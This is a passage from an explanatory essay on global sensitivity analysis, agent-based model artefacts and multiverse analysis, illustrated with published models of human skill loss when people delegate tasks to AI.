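*SSRCA* (2025), which applies the method to agent-based models, equivalently defines the total index as the average variance in Y that remains when every input except X_i is known, divided by Var(Y). If the index is close to 0, the modeller can set X_i to any value in its range with little effect on the output.

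An input can have a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. This happens in the earlier example, Y = X₁·X₂, with both inputs independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Each input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3, so the variance of Y is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. For any fixed X₁, the average of Y is X₁ times the average of X₂, which is always 0. Therefore S₁ = 0, and by symmetry S₂ = 0. The total index of X₁ is 1 − Var(E[Y | X₂])/Var(Y) = 1 − 0 = 1, and so is that of X₂. Neither input affects the average output by itself, so all of the variance comes from their interaction. The total indices add up to 2 because both include this interaction.

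If both rates are independent and uniformly distributed over the ranges above, the forgetting rate has a first-order index of about 0.63 for the critical practice share, and the learning rate has an index of about 0.36. Interactions account for less than 1% of the variance. The one-at-a-time analysis therefore failed because it never varied both rates at once, not because of a hidden interaction. The indices also suggest that researchers who want to narrow the estimate should measure the forgetting rate first.

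The usual way to estimate the indices is to draw two separate samples of N combinations. For each of the k inputs, the modeller then makes a copy of the first sample and replaces that input's values with those from the second. Running the model on all the samples takes N(k + 2) runs, or 12,000 for 10 inputs and N = 1,000. At a minute per run, this takes more than eight days on a single processor. Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models*, show how to obtain the slope of the output with respect to every parameter from a single simulation. This requires much less computation, but slopes give only local information. Norton, Bergman and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations*, warn that a full exploration can become impractical as agent-based models gain parameters. Models with random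 events require even more computation because they need several runs per combination. Modellers often reduce the computation with a surrogate, a fast statistical approximation of the model.

Finally, the modeller has to check that the estimates have converged. Estimates from small samples are noisy and can be negative, which is impossible for a true index. A common check is to recalculate the indices from random subsets of the runs to get a confidence interval, then double N and see whether the ranking changes. If two inputs have indices of 0.30 and 0.25, each with a margin of error of 0.10, the modeller can't yet tell which matters more.

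### When outcomes fall into two clusters

Variance measures how far outcomes typically lie from their average, so it summarizes them poorly when none is near the average, as often happens in models with tipping points. In the equations of Park and colleagues, people end up either fully skilled or with no skill. If half of the runs end in each state, average skill is 0.5, though no run ends there. The variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 whether 10% or 90% of runs end in collapse, so you can't tell from the variance alone whether collapse is rare or common.

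Averages within a run can mislead in the same way. In the agent-based version, average skill ends at 0.594 when AI capability is 0.85. The supplement reports that some simulated people keep high skill while the skill of others collapses, so the average describes few of them well. The average could be the same if everyone kept about 60% of their skill.

A better output for such models is the probability of crossing a threshold that matters. In the practice example, people who do 20% of tasks themselves and delegate the rest regain lost skill only if the learning rate is more than four times the forgetting rate. If both rates are distributed uniformly and independently over the tested ranges, about 6% of combinations meet this condition. The calculation assumes that people can't relearn a skill from nothing.

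The modeller can then use Monte Carlo filtering to find which inputs separate the runs that crossed the threshold from those that did not. This involves comparing the distribution of each input in the two groups, often with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In the successful 6% of combinations, the forgetting rate is always below 0.025 and the learning rate always above 0.04. The distance is about 0.90 for forgetting and 0.42 for learning, so the forgetting rate separates success from failure more sharply. Filtering examines one input at a time, while a later technique, scenario discovery, looks for combinations of ranges that lead to failure.

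Other methods compare whole distributions without choosing a threshold. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) lists two of the best known, Emanuele Borgonovo's delta (2007) and Francesca Pianosi and Thorsten Wagener's PAWN (2015). Both measure how much the distribution of the output changes when one input is fixed. Delta is half the area between the output's probability density curves with and without the input fixed, averaged over the possible values of the input. It ranges from 0, if the input has no effect on the distribution, to 1. PAWN instead uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two cumulative distributions, and summarises it over the fixed values by, for example, the median or maximum.

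These measures can detect effects that first-order indices miss. In the product example, Y is normally positive half of the time and negative the other half, but if X₁ is 0, Y is certain to be 0. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between these two distributions is 0.5, although S₁ is 0. However, Kozlova and Yeomans note that a statistical distance is harder to interpret than a share of the variance.

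### What published analyses do

Saltelli and colleagues checked how often modellers follow this advice. They searched for articles from 2012 to 2017 about sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty, and took the 20 most cited in each of 19 fields. They reviewed 324 papers and kept 280. Of these, 41% used a global method, 34% changed one input at a time, and 25% had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis at all. The social sciences did fairly well, with 10 of 21 papers using a global method and five changing one input at a time. In economics and finance, five of 18 papers used a global method and eight changed one input at a time.

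The share of inadequate analyses depends on how one counts. The abstract gives 42% as the share of papers that failed to explore the inputs properly, while the conclusion gives "up to 65%". If every model of unclear form was linear, so that changing one input at a time was acceptable, the figure is still above 20%. According to UAB's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a news item from the Autonomous University of Barcelona, Saltelli himself had earlier put the share of erroneous analyses much higher, at 96%. The sample probably understates the problem, since it consists of highly cited papers and less prominent work may be less careful.

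A newer survey found worse practice in one field. Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed 131 journal articles on real options, a way of valuing investments that managers can delay or change. Of these, 66% changed one input at a time, 22% changed two at a time, and only four articles used global sensitivity analysis. Two thirds of the articles tested between two and five inputs. All 131 mentioned sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords. Most papers on real options do not, so the field as a whole probably does less sensitivity analysis than this sample.

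Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons, including a lack of training in statistics and the habit of copying methods from well-known papers. They also note that running a model on unusual combinations of inputs often makes it crash or malfunction, which puts modellers off even though such runs are a good way to find errors in the code. Another reason is that an honest analysis may produce a range of results so wide that the model no longer supports any conclusion.

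### The objection that ranges are judgements

A global analysis depends on the ranges someone chose for the inputs, so it is less objective than it looks. Saltelli and colleagues concede that sensitivity analyses "are themselves uncertain" for this reason, and warn that modellers may "massage" the inputs until the output looks right. They add that in disputes over regulation, companies tend to exaggerate uncertainty to avoid new rules, while regulators tend to understate it.

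Different ranges can reverse the result. Suppose better evidence narrowed the forgetting rate to between 0.02 and 0.04, while the learning rate could still be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.10. The learning rate's first-order index would rise from 0.36 to about 0.84, and the forgetting rate's would fall from 0.63 to about 0.16. Researchers should then study learning first, even though the equation has not changed.

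The result also depends on the shape of the distribution. A uniform distribution from 0.01 to 0.10 makes a forgetting rate equally likely to fall above or below 0.055. A modeller who doesn't know the order of magnitude might prefer to treat every doubling as equally likely, so that a rate between 0.01 and 0.02 is as likely as one between 0.02 and 0.04. This lowers the median to about 0.032. If both rates follow this second distribution, the proportion of combinations in which doing 20% of tasks is enough rises from 6% to 11%. Either figure can be read as the probability that the policy would work in the real world only if the modeller actually believes the distribution behind it.

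This is a good reason to publish the ranges with the evidence for them and to repeat the analysis with ranges a critic would choose. Going back to changing one input at a time would not solve the problem, because that method also needs ranges and assumes that all the other inputs are exactly right.

Some conclusions depend less on these choices. The practice share always rises with the forgetting rate and falls with the learning rate, so its limits of 9% and 83% can be calculated from the ends of the ranges, without assuming which values are likely. The condition that people must learn more than four times as fast as they forget doesn't depend on the ranges, and researchers can compare it directly with data. In the baseline simulation, the ratio of the learning rate to the forgetting rate is 1.7. When Park and colleagues fitted the model to PISA scores, using internet adoption in place of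 AI use, they estimated a learning rate of 0.013 and a forgetting rate of 0.004, a ratio of 3.25. Their confidence interval for the learning rate runs from 0.008 to 0.038, so with the forgetting rate held at 0.004, the ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 9.5, and a 20% practice share might or might not be enough.

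## Chance, starting conditions and code in agent-based models

The formula for the critical practice share always gives the same answer for the same two rates, but an agent-based model can give a different answer on every run because its simulated people meet, choose and make mistakes partly at random. The modeler also has to specify many things that an equation for the average person leaves out: the rules people follow, who interacts with whom, how many people there are, how they start, the order in which they act and when the run ends. Any of these choices can create or prevent a collapse, so a sweep over the parameters tests only part of the model.

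### How much of the variation is chance

A computer generates its random events from a starting number called a seed. Repeating a run with the same parameters and a new seed gives a replicate. Replicates differ from each other only by chance, so the modeller can split the variance of an output Y into two parts, with X standing for all the parameters together:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])

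The first term is the average variance among replicates, which is due to chance. The second is the variance of the average outcome across parameter settings. Suppose final skill has a standard deviation of 0.2 among replicates, and its true average has a standard deviation of 0.1 across settings. The variances are 0.04 and 0.01, so with one run per setting, the parameters account for 20% of the variation. If the modeller averages 50 replicates per setting, the variance due to chance falls to 0.04/50 = 0.0008, and the parameters account for 93% of the variation in the averages.

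The number of replicates needed depends on the claim. In this example, 50 replicates estimate average skill at one setting to within about 0.06, with 95% confidence. They estimate the probability of a collapse much less precisely. If half of the 50 runs collapse, the margin of error is 14 percentage points, and cutting it to 5 would take about 385 runs. If the true probability is 1%, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 runs collapses. Modellers often add replicates until the results stop changing, but results can look stable because a rare outcome has not happened yet.

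An average over replicates can also hide how the results vary between runs. If half of 100 simulated people lose their skills on average, about half may lose them in every run, or everyone may lose them in half of the runs and nobody in the rest. The share who lose their skills has a standard deviation between runs of about 5 percentage points if people lose them independently, and 50 points if they all lose them together. The whole society risks losing the skill only in the second case. Plotting the result of every run makes the difference obvious.

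A Sobol analysis of ten inputs, with 12,000 parameter settings and 50 replicates of each, needs 600,000 runs, which would take one processor 417 days at a minute per run. Treating the seed as an eleventh input takes only 13,000 runs, and the seed's total index is then the share of the variance due to chance. But with so few runs per setting, the modeller can't tell whether the outcomes at any one setting fall into two clusters.

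### Changing the rules as well as the numbers

In *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022) point out that a global analysis of the parameters still holds all behavioural rules fixed. They propose treating each rule as an input with a few possible versions and running the model with every combination of rules and parameter values.

They tried this on the Garbage Can Model, a classic simulation of decision-making in organisations. People, problems, solutions and opportunities to decide move around a grid, and people can make a decision when they share a cell with an opportunity and a solution. If the cell also contains a problem, they can solve it only if they are able enough and the solution is good enough. They often make decisions when no problem is present, or get stuck until the problem moves away. The researchers varied three rules and seven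 parameters, and ran each of the 11,664 resulting combinations 100 times. On average, only 10.3% of decisions solved a problem.

The rule that mattered most determines whether problems are ranked so that minor ones can come up only in minor decisions. It still mattered most when the parameter ranges were much wider. The authors also tested two conjectures. The first, that ranking problems lowers the share of decisions that solve one, had no statistically significant exceptions. The second, that more opportunities to decide raise this share, failed in 26.5% of cases, all of them with unranked problems. A modeller who had kept problems ranked and varied only the numerical parameters would have found no exceptions and called the second conjecture robust.

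Sobol indices have another weakness for agent-based models. They summarise the whole parameter space at once, so they can't show which region leads to which kind of outcome, as Rohr and Nardini (2025) explain in *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models*. Plotting the outcome against one parameter at a time can reveal sudden jumps, but it misses interactions. Rohr and Nardini instead sort the runs into groups with similar outcomes and compare the parameters that produced each group. In 54,450 runs of a tumour model, they found four typical patterns, and their ranking of the parameters was similar to the one from Sobol indices.

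They also check how much the pattern depends on chance. They form the groups using half of the replicates at each setting, then see whether the other half fall into the same group. If the two halves often fall into different groups, the parameters alone don't determine the outcome. The large experiment varied only two parameters at a time, so it could not detect a pattern that requires three unusual values together. The modeller also has to choose the number of groups, and a rare collapse could be placed in a larger group and go unnoticed.

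### Surrogates and automatic differentiation

When the full model is too slow, a modeller can run it at a limited number of settings and fit a surrogate to the results. A surrogate can also replace only part of a model. Norton and colleagues describe a tumour model in which a neural network replaced the equations inside each simulated immune cell and was over 98% accurate.

Munson, Dey and Mak (2026), in *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems*, use a surrogate to test whether the best policy stays the same when uncertain conditions change. Knowing this is often more useful to a government than knowing whether the outcome changes. They applied the method to Sugarscape, a model in which simulated people gather sugar from a grid and die if they run out, and quickly found policies that improved on simpler approaches. In their experiments, they looked for the best average outcome,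 so a policy with a good average and a small risk of disaster could still rank first.

Many statistical surrogates also assume that the output changes smoothly, but Norton and colleagues warn that it may not do so near tipping points. Suppose skill ends at 0.9 whenever AI capability is below 0.85 and at 0.1 whenever it is above. A surrogate that draws a straight line between runs at 0.80 and 0.90 predicts a skill of 0.5 halfway between them, so a sudden collapse looks like a gradual decline. If the collapse happens only in a small region that none of the original runs reached, the surrogate will not show it. The modeller should therefore run the full model again wherever the surrogate puts the threshold, and also at some randomly chosen settings.

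Automatic differentiation keeps the full model and calculates how each step of a run responds to a tiny change in the parameters. Agent-based models make this difficult because people in them make all-or-nothing choices, such as which firm to join, and such choices have no slope. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues got around this by modifying an epidemic model, a model of how firms form, and Sugarscape. They compared the resulting slopes with those from rerunning each model with slightly different parameters. The slopes can be unreliable when a model behaves very differently from its mean-field approximation, which treats everyone as facing average conditions. Even a correct slope can be close to zero in a society just short of a collapse, so it may not reveal the risk.

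### Errors and artefacts

A surprising result may come from the mechanism of interest or from something the modeller never meant to study. Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, distinguish two ways the second can happen. An error occurs when the model does something other than what its developer believes it does, for example if the code is supposed to update every person but skips some of them. An artefact is a significant result caused by an auxiliary assumption that the developer wrongly believes to be irrelevant. For example, a pattern is an artefact if it appears on a grid of square cells but vanishes on a grid of hexagons, and the developer thought the shape didn't matter. Searching the code for bugs will not reveal an artefact like this, because the code may be doing exactly what the developer intended.

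The length of a run can easily produce an artefact. Suppose a simulated society has a 0.1% chance of collapsing at each step and never recovers. About 18% of runs will have collapsed after 200 steps, 33% after 400 and 86% after 2,000. If a modeller stopped at 200 steps and reported that most societies survive, that result would be due to the length of the run.

Population size can have a similar effect. If 100 people each delegate a task half of the time, at least 60 of them will do so at the same step about 3% of the time. With 10,000 people, the share practically never reaches 60%. If 60% is enough to set off a collapse, only the small society will collapse by chance. Borgonovo and colleagues checked for this by increasing the number of agents of each type from 25 to 40 while keeping the grid equally crowded, and got the same results. They caution that models with many more agents might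 behave differently.

### The order in which people act

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May published a model of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Their players sat on a grid, played against their neighbours, and then copied whoever nearby had scored highest. Defectors usually take over when everyone plays everyone, but on the grid cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely in shifting patterns. Others took this as evidence that territory favours cooperation.

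All the players in this model changed strategy at the same moment. Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), objected that real societies rarely have a clock that synchronises everyone's actions. They rebuilt the model on a grid of 99 by 99 players, with one defector in the centre, and reproduced the published pattern. Then they let at most one player change at a time, keeping the average rate of change the same. Within about a hundred generations, everyone was defecting. The same happened whenever the starting population contained at least one defector.

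The order in which players update can matter. Suppose two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns 1.9 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. Each player plays against its eight neighbours and itself. Along a straight border between the two groups, a defector touches three cooperators and scores 5.7, while the cooperators facing it score 6, so the defector will switch. If the whole row of defectors switches at once, cooperation spreads. But if only one switches, the defector beside it now touches four cooperators and scores 7.6, while the best cooperator nearby scores 7. That defector keeps defecting, and the player who switched is likely to switch back.

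Nowak and colleagues replied that their essential results also hold in continuous time, with irregular positions and with partly random winners. Both sides could be right for different payoffs. If a defector earned 1.7 from a cooperator instead of 1.9, the defector in the example would score only 6.8, less than the 7 of its best neighbour, and would switch. Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, later studied cases between synchronous and asynchronous updating and found evidence of an abrupt transition.

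Huberman and Glance also found that cooperation increased when players acted one at a time on outdated scores, and increased more with longer delays. Neither simultaneous nor one-at-a-time updating is therefore a safe default. In a model of delegation, schools might all adopt an AI tool at the start of a year, while individual workers change their habits at different times. The modeller should choose the order that suits the decision and check whether the result depends on it.

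### Rounding that changes the outcome

Computers usually store numbers in binary with a limited number of digits. Just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form, 0.1 has no exact binary form, so the computer stores a close approximation. Izquierdo and Polhill (2006), in *Is Your Model Susceptible to Floating-Point Errors?*, give the example of a simulated creature that starts with 0.6 units of energy, spends 0.2 and then 0.4, and dies if its energy falls below zero. It should end with exactly zero and survive. In standard floating-point arithmetic, the result is slightly below zero, roughly −0.00000000000000006, so the creature dies.

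Rounding errors can change whole simulations. Izquierdo and Polhill tested a version of Robert Axelrod's metanorms model, in which people may punish those who break a norm and those who fail to punish norm-breakers. Dividing all the payoffs by 10 should make no difference, because people only compare them. Yet the results differed in 999 of 1,000 pairs of runs with matching seeds. Multiplying the payoffs by 10 produced identical results in all 1,000 pairs, because computers store whole numbers of this size exactly.

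*The Ghost in the Model (and Other Effects of Floating Point Arithmetic)* (Polhill, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2005) reports rounding errors that affected two published models. In one, land managers choose between uses for their land. With certain parameter values, rounding errors created "ghost" managers who should not have existed. Two land uses should have remained about equally common, but one gradually declined as the ghosts accumulated.

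The other was a well-known model of a stock market. One version used a mathematically equivalent form of one formula, much like replacing (a − b)/c with a/c − b/c. Another added up the traders' orders in reverse. Both matched the original to six decimal places until they diverged from it at steps 1,926 and 2,007.

The land model is the more worrying case, since its errors all pushed in one direction. Two runs of a simulated stock market can differ at every step and still have the same average price and frequency of crashes. Izquierdo and Polhill stress that the important question is whether the errors affect the conclusion the modeller wants to draw. To find out, the modeller can compare many runs of each version instead of a single pair. It also helps to use values that binary can store exactly, such as 1/1024 instead of 0.001. A more thorough remedy is interval arithmetic, which stores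 a lower and an upper bound for each number to show when rounding could change a decision.

### Rebuilding a model from its description

Galán and colleagues point out that papers usually describe a model in ordinary mathematics, while the results come from a program that only approximates it. They recommend writing the program again in another language and running it on another platform. Ideally, someone who has never seen the original code does this from the published description alone, since a person who works from the code may copy its mistakes. Two programs with random events will rarely match run by run, so their distributions of results should be compared instead.

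Rebuilding influential models has exposed problems in them. According to Borgonovo and colleagues, researchers who returned to the Garbage Can Model found that the original program did not match the theory it was supposed to represent. For example, the program included only one opportunity to decide, while the theory seems to call for several. When José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt Axelrod's model of norms in 2005, they could get the opposite of his results by running it longer, slightly changing some parameters or changing arbitrary assumptions.

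A successful rebuild shows that the model's description is complete and that the result doesn't come from one person's coding error. But the new program contains the same assumptions, so it can also reproduce an artefact of them. Huberman and Glance found the artefact they reported only because they changed the model after reproducing it.

### Five checks to run after the parameter sweep

- **Double the run length.** If the share of runs that collapse keeps rising, any probability of collapse needs a time limit attached to it.
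- **Vary the start.** Include starting points close to the bad outcome and close to the good one, as well as the usual baseline.
- **Change the update order.** Let everyone act at once, then one at a time in random order, then in groups.
- **Change the population size.** Try ten times as many people and a tenth as many, with the same number of contacts per person.
- **Rebuild from the description.** Give the paper, without the code, to someone else, and write down every question they have to ask.

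## Varying the equations across many defensible versions of a model

None of those five checks changes the equations for learning, forgetting and delegation. To test the equations, a modeller has to write other versions that an informed critic would accept and see which conclusions hold in all of them. Statisticians have a systematic method for a related problem, the many choices researchers make when they analyse data.

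### Multiverse analysis

Researchers can usually analyze the same raw data in more than one reasonable way. They decide whom to exclude, where to draw the line between two categories, and how to combine several answers into one score. *Increasing Transparency* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposes listing the reasonable options for each decision and running every combination, a method called multiverse analysis.

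Steegen and colleagues tried the method on a study that linked women's fertility to how religious they said they were, with opposite effects for single women and women in relationships. In the first sample of 275 women, the published analysis gave a p-value of 0.012, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 1.2% of the time. They found five arbitrary decisions behind this number, with several options for each: five ways to define the fertile days, two ways to estimate the date of the next period, three ways to decide who counted as single, three rules about cycle length and two about women who were unsure of their dates. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty were inconsistent, for example because they used one measure of cycle length to exclude women and another to estimate their next period. Of the remaining 120, only seven gave a significant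 result (a p-value below 0.05).

A multiverse analysis also shows which decisions affect the result. In a second sample, 49% of 210 combinations gave a significant result for social attitudes. The result depended largely on how the analysis treated women who had ticked "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect was almost always significant if the analysis counted them as single, and never if it counted them as in a relationship. If it left them out, the result varied with the other decisions. A clearer question would have removed that decision and cut the first sample's 120 combinations to 40. Steegen and colleagues call this "deflating" the multiverse.

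### Specification curves

*Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) adds a standard graph and a significance test. The three had set out the method in a 2015 working paper, *Specification Curve*, where they applied it to a study's claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously.

The first step is to list the reasonable specifications, which are the versions of the analysis that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate each other. Combining the options for five decisions, such as which storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a name, produced 1,728 specifications.

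The second step is to run them all and plot the estimates from lowest to highest. Below each estimate, a column of dots marks the choices that produced it, so readers can see which choices go with high or low results. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates had the sign the original study predicted, but only 37 were significant.

The third step tests the curve as a whole. The researcher shuffles the names among the storms, which breaks any link between names and deaths, and runs all 1,728 specifications again. The researcher repeats this many times to see what curves look like when names have no effect, then compares the real curve with them.

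### From data analysis to formal models

A modeller can follow the same procedure up to the significance test, but the decisions are now about the form of the equations, such as how forgetting depends on skill or whether social pressure can reduce delegation as well as increase it. Every version has to include the mechanism the claim is about (the core) and behave sensibly, for example by keeping skill between 0 and 1.

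Suppose a model allows two forms of forgetting, three kinds of social pressure (none, one-way and two-way), two strengths of pressure, and AI that either stays the same or improves. This gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. Without social pressure, its strength has no meaning, so four combinations are duplicates and 20 remain. Other combinations contradict themselves, such as a rule that people must do 20% of tasks themselves in a society that starts with 90% delegation. The modeller runs each remaining version from the same starting points, sweeps its parameters, and plots the outcome above the choices.

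Giving the versions comparable parameters is harder, because a forgetting rate of 0.03 in one equation may mean something different in another. Where possible, the modeller should fit every version to the same observation, such as how much skill people lose in their first three months without practice.

Few published studies seem to apply the method to formal models under this name. A workshop announcement from the University of Mannheim mentions a collaborative multiverse analysis of multinomial processing tree models, which use the frequencies of people's answers to estimate the probabilities of hidden mental steps, but these models are still fitted to data. Borgonovo and colleagues crossed three behavioural rules with seven parameters in an experiment on the Garbage Can Model. They describe it as sensitivity analysis, but it is closer to the kind of analysis required for a model of society.

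### A second model of delegation

Huang and Vishnoi offer another way to write the equations of dependence on AI. With H for human skill, D for delegation and K for AI skill, as in the model by Park and colleagues, their equations are:

dH/dt = H(1 − H)[(1 − D)(1 − H) − sDH]

dD/dt = cD(1 − D)[(1 − H)² − (1 − K)²]

Here s is the strength of decay (2 by default), and c is the speed at which learners adjust their reliance on AI. The squared terms in the second equation are losses, which measure how badly each party performs. A learner with a skill of 0.6 has a loss of 0.16 and an AI with a skill of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04, so the learner delegates more. The model does not include social pressure.

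An unstable equilibrium lies between the two stable outcomes, where the learner is as skilled as the AI and delegates a share (1 − K)/(1 − K + sK) of tasks. A boundary runs through this point. Learners who start with more delegation than the boundary allows for their skill eventually lose all their skill, and those who start with less become fully skilled. If the AI's skill is 0.5, a learner who matches it can start by delegating up to a third of tasks and still become fully skilled. If both have a skill of 0.9, the limit is about 5%.

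Huang and Vishnoi prove that this boundary exists and that it rises with the learner's skill. They also prove that learners who start out less skilled than the AI eventually perform worse than they would have without it, even if AI helps them at first. These proofs cover the main model. The paper then changes one part of the model at a time:

| Variant | Support for the two-outcome pattern |
|---|---|
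| AI is better at some tasks than others | Exact reduction to the main model |
| Learners misjudge the AI's skill | Mathematical analysis |
| Errors are penalised by a power other than the square | Equilibrium calculated, basins simulated |
| Learners' comparisons with AI are noisy | Simulation |
| There are two skills instead of one | Mainly simulation |
| Learners also learn from the AI's output | Low-skill outcome calculated, basins simulated |
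| AI improves over time | Approximate analysis and simulation |
| AI works better for skilled users | Mainly simulation |

The first two variants hardly test the equations, because each is the main model with a different value of K. For example, an AI that is perfect at half of all tasks and has a skill of 0.4 at the rest has an average loss of 0.18. Learners respond to it exactly as they would to an AI with a skill of 0.58 at every task. The proofs about long-run outcomes therefore carry over, but the variants' agreement with the main model adds little evidence.

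The other variants change the results more. If learners also pick up skill from the AI's output, the low-skill outcome is no longer zero skill. When that effect is half as strong as decay, people who delegate everything end up with a third of the AI's skill. If the AI's output depends entirely on the user's skill, using AI is never better or worse than working alone, so delegation never changes and the mechanism disappears. With any weaker dependence, the mechanism remains.

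Huang and Vishnoi report that all the variants keep two stable outcomes with a boundary between them, so small differences at the start can decide where a learner ends up. When the AI improves over time, this result depends on treating its skill as fixed at each moment. Under their equation for improvement, the gap between the AI's skill and 1 shrinks exponentially, while a learner's gap can shrink no faster than 1/t, where t is time. The AI therefore eventually overtakes every learner, and anyone who still delegates even slightly begins to delegate more. Given unlimited time, only the low-skill outcome remains, though reaching it may take very long if delegation first falls close to zero. Simulations of limited length can easily miss this.

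Every variant also keeps the assumption that people delegate more when they see AI outperform them. The paper never combines the variants, so it can't show how they interact, just as changing one parameter at a time can't show how parameters interact.

### An eight-cell grid

Even a small grid can show whether a conclusion depends on the equations. The grid below combines the two published forms of forgetting with four floors on practice, the minimum share of tasks that people must do themselves. It assumes that people delegate everything else, as they eventually would if the AI stayed better than them. Each cell gives the level at which skill settles. These values are original calculations from the published equations, and neither paper contains the comparison.

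| Form of forgetting | No floor | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, ε = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Huang and Vishnoi (s = 2) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Without a floor, skill eventually disappears in both models. With a floor of 10% or 20%, it still disappears in the first model but not in the second. Only the first model has the 37.5% critical practice share below which skill cannot grow back.

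The reason is clearest from the point where learning and forgetting balance. With P for the share of tasks people do themselves, and after cancelling common factors, the conditions are:

Park and colleagues: (1 − H)P = (β/α)D

Huang and Vishnoi: (1 − H)P = sDH

The ratio β/α plays the same role as s, so the conditions differ only in the final H. When skill is near zero, learning and forgetting in the first model are both proportional to skill, so whichever is stronger stays stronger however little skill is left. In the second model, forgetting is proportional to the square of skill, so it shrinks faster than learning as skill falls, and any regular practice eventually outweighs it. For people with a skill of 0.01 who do 20% of tasks themselves, forgetting is 2.4 times as strong as learning in the first model, while learning is about 12 times as strong as forgetting in the second.

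The two rows also differ in the strength of forgetting, since β/α is 0.6 in the first model and s is 2 in the second. Giving both models the same strength doesn't remove the contrast. With s at 0.6, skill in the second model settles at 0, 0.16, 0.29 and 0.53 across the four floors. With β/α at 2, skill in the first model is zero at all four. Restoring ε, the small capacity to relearn from nothing, to 0.01 in the first model gives 0, 0.002, 0.007 and 0.15, which is hardly better at the lower floors.

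Park and colleagues base their model on three axioms: learning requires existing capability, learning requires practice, and disuse causes forgetting. Both forms of forgetting satisfy all three, so the axioms don't imply a critical practice share. Huang and Vishnoi say they chose the square because it made the analysis tractable; they didn't derive it from evidence about memory. One of their variants replaces the square with another power in both the penalty for errors and the decay term. With a power of 1, forgetting at near-zero skill is again proportional to skill, and a critical share reappears at s/(1 + s), which is 67% for s = 2 and 37.5% for s = 0.6.

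To find out which form is right, researchers would need to follow people with little skill left who still practise a little, and see whether their skill levels off or keeps falling. The existing fits can't show which is right because Park and colleagues fitted each forgetting rate for education, medicine, navigation and aviation to a single measured decline. They acknowledge that such a fit has zero degrees of freedom. Another equation with one adjustable rate could match the same decline. Until someone collects better data, a regulator shouldn't treat 37.5% as a known threshold, or rely on a 10% floor to preserve some skill.

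### What the grid cannot say

Simonsohn's final step, a significance test across all specifications, has no equivalent for formal models. Researchers can shuffle the names of hurricanes because the data might have shown no effect. A formal model's results follow from its equations, so there is nothing to shuffle, and the grid as a whole has no null distribution or p-value. The nearest substitute is to switch off the core mechanism and check that the result disappears. Huang and Vishnoi do this by holding delegation fixed, which leaves only one stable outcome.

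The grid contains the versions that somebody thought of, many of which share assumptions, so it is not a random sample of possible models. Some skill survives in four of the eight cells above, but this doesn't mean that skill has a 50% chance of surviving. Adding floors of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% would raise the share to 12 of 16, or 75%, without any new information about people or AI.

*What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, discusses this mistake, which an earlier survey of multiverse graphs called the "illusion of probability". Readers tend to believe the result that appears most often, although the versions may not be equally plausible or independent. The survey recommended treating every result from a justified version as possible, however rarely it appears. For a formal model, one defensible version without the collapse is therefore enough to show that the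 collapse depends on something still unsettled. Anyone who wants a probability has to weight each version and defend the weights.

### The objection that poor versions dilute good ones

*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) warns that a large multiverse can hide a real effect. If an analysis involves five decisions with two options each, and one option is clearly better every time, only one of the 32 combinations (3%) makes all the right choices. With three options per decision, only one of 243 combinations (0.4%) does.

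They demonstrated this with simulated data on inflammation and depression, in which they set the true effect to 0.20. Combining every choice of measure, control variable and rule for outliers gave 1,216 specifications with a median effect of 0.01. Only 27% were significant, some of them in the wrong direction. Much of the error came from controlling for fatigue, which both inflammation and depression caused in the simulated data. After dropping unjustified options, they had two sets of six specifications.

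They sort decisions by what the analyst knows about the options. If the options are equivalent, all of them belong in the multiverse. If one is better, the analyst should use it. If nobody knows whether they are equivalent or which is better, the analyst should explore them separately instead of pooling them, which is why there were two sets of six. The choice between the two forms of forgetting is uncertain in this way. The rows should not be averaged together, because the average skill across all eight cells, 0.06, describes neither model.

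Rohrer and colleagues accept these distinctions in theory but doubt that they will help much in practice. Social scientists are often unsure which options are equivalent, so they would need many separate analyses, and each researcher could end up with a different multiverse. A researcher who hasn't preregistered a plan could also decide which versions are equivalent after seeing which ones support the preferred result. Rohrer and colleagues give the example of two teams that ran specification curves on the same data about teenagers and digital technology. One concluded that any link with well-being was small. The other made different choices, looked specifically at girls and social media, and found a substantial negative link.

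They think a multiverse works better for criticising a result than for establishing one. A critic can reasonably include any version that researchers might plausibly have used, even if some versions answer slightly different questions. Someone trying to estimate an effect can't do this, because differences between the questions would then look like uncertainty about the answer. Steegen and colleagues had already conceded that choosing the options is subjective, but argued that reporting a single arbitrary combination is much more misleading.

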